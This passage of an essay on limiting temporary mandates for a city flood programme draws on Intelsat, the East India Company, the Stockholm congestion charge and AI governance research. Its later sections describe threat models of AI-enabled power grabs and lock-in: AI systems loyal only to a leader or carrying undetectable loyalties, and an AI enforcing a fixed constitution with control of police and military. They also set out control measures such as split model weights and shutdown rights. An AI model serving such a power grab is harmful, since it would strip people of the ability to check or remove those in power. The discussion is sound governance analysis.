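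Intelsat, an international organisation that built a global satellite network, is a successful example of taking power back. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States held 60.1% of the votes and an American company, COMSAT, managed the system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), America got these terms quickly in return for a promise to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969, and the agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, however much of the network the country used, and ended COMSAT's management after a transition.

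America could have refused to give up its majority, but it had created Intelsat largely to win goodwill during the Cold War, and the network needed ground stations in other countries. It therefore still depended on those who would review its power. The interim agreements also required their successors to keep certain principles, including a single global system, so the review did not allow a completely fresh start. This gives the council a reason to look closely at anything in a temporary mandate that will outlast it.

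### Starting small

The council could instead give several processes small pilot mandates and expand the mandates of those that did well. This would show how they handle real decisions, and a failure would do less harm than under a ten-year mandate. But as in a trial, the company could behave well until it held the full mandate.

The holder may also use what it gains at one stage to influence the next. England's East India Company began in 1600 with a 15-year monopoly on trade. A parliamentary inquiry in 1695 found that it had paid large bribes while seeking a new charter. By 1765 it was collecting taxes in Bengal. Parliament later took away its trading privileges but did not end its rule in India until 1858, after a major rebellion.

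Stockholm handled a pilot better, though it was testing a policy rather than a governing body. The city charged drivers for entering the centre from January to July 2006, then stopped the charge and held a referendum in September. Residents narrowly voted to bring the charge back, and it returned in 2007. Because the charge had already stopped, its supporters had to win the vote to restore it. The council could do the same by letting each pilot lapse and returning its staff and money to the city before deciding whether to enlarge it.

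### When power no longer needs cooperation

In many of these cases, review worked because the people in power needed others to obey them. Recent writers on AI have considered what happens when they don't. Forethought describes three dangers: AI systems loyal to individual leaders instead of institutions, AI systems with loyalties that nobody can detect, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. An AI system that obeyed only the head of the winning process could do what Caesar's soldiers did for him. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, adds that surveillance and persuasion technologies could help small groups entrench their rule.

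Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how a dominant power might make its rules permanent by training an advanced AI system to enforce a constitution, giving that system control of the police and the military, and storing copies in many places. It could reload the original from time to time to check that later versions hadn't drifted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, argue that such institutions could pursue fixed goals for at least millions of years. Their argument concerns what may become technically possible, and it assumes AI that reliably keeps the goals its makers chose. If it is right, an expiry date would do little to constrain a holder of power that can prevent anyone from enforcing it.

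Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drafts an interim treaty for a joint project to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. A permanent treaty would be due within five years of such AI being built or in 2045, whichever came first. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted AI model, and the leaders of all the founding countries could shut down the project's data centres.

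These physical controls matter more than the deadline, because the renegotiation might happen as late as five years after the project became extremely powerful. They would have to work against the strongest member, which would host half the computing capacity and could try to seize or replace the rest. Forethought calls the draft a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

A city's flood programme involves far less power, so the council can use simpler versions of the same controls. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends requiring several independent authorisations for extreme actions, and the council could do this for demolishing homes or opening a floodgate. The council could also deny the winner control of the bank account, the flood records and the appointment of reviewers, and release money one year at a time. If the company's panel then refused to leave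 at the end of its term, it would have no money for construction.
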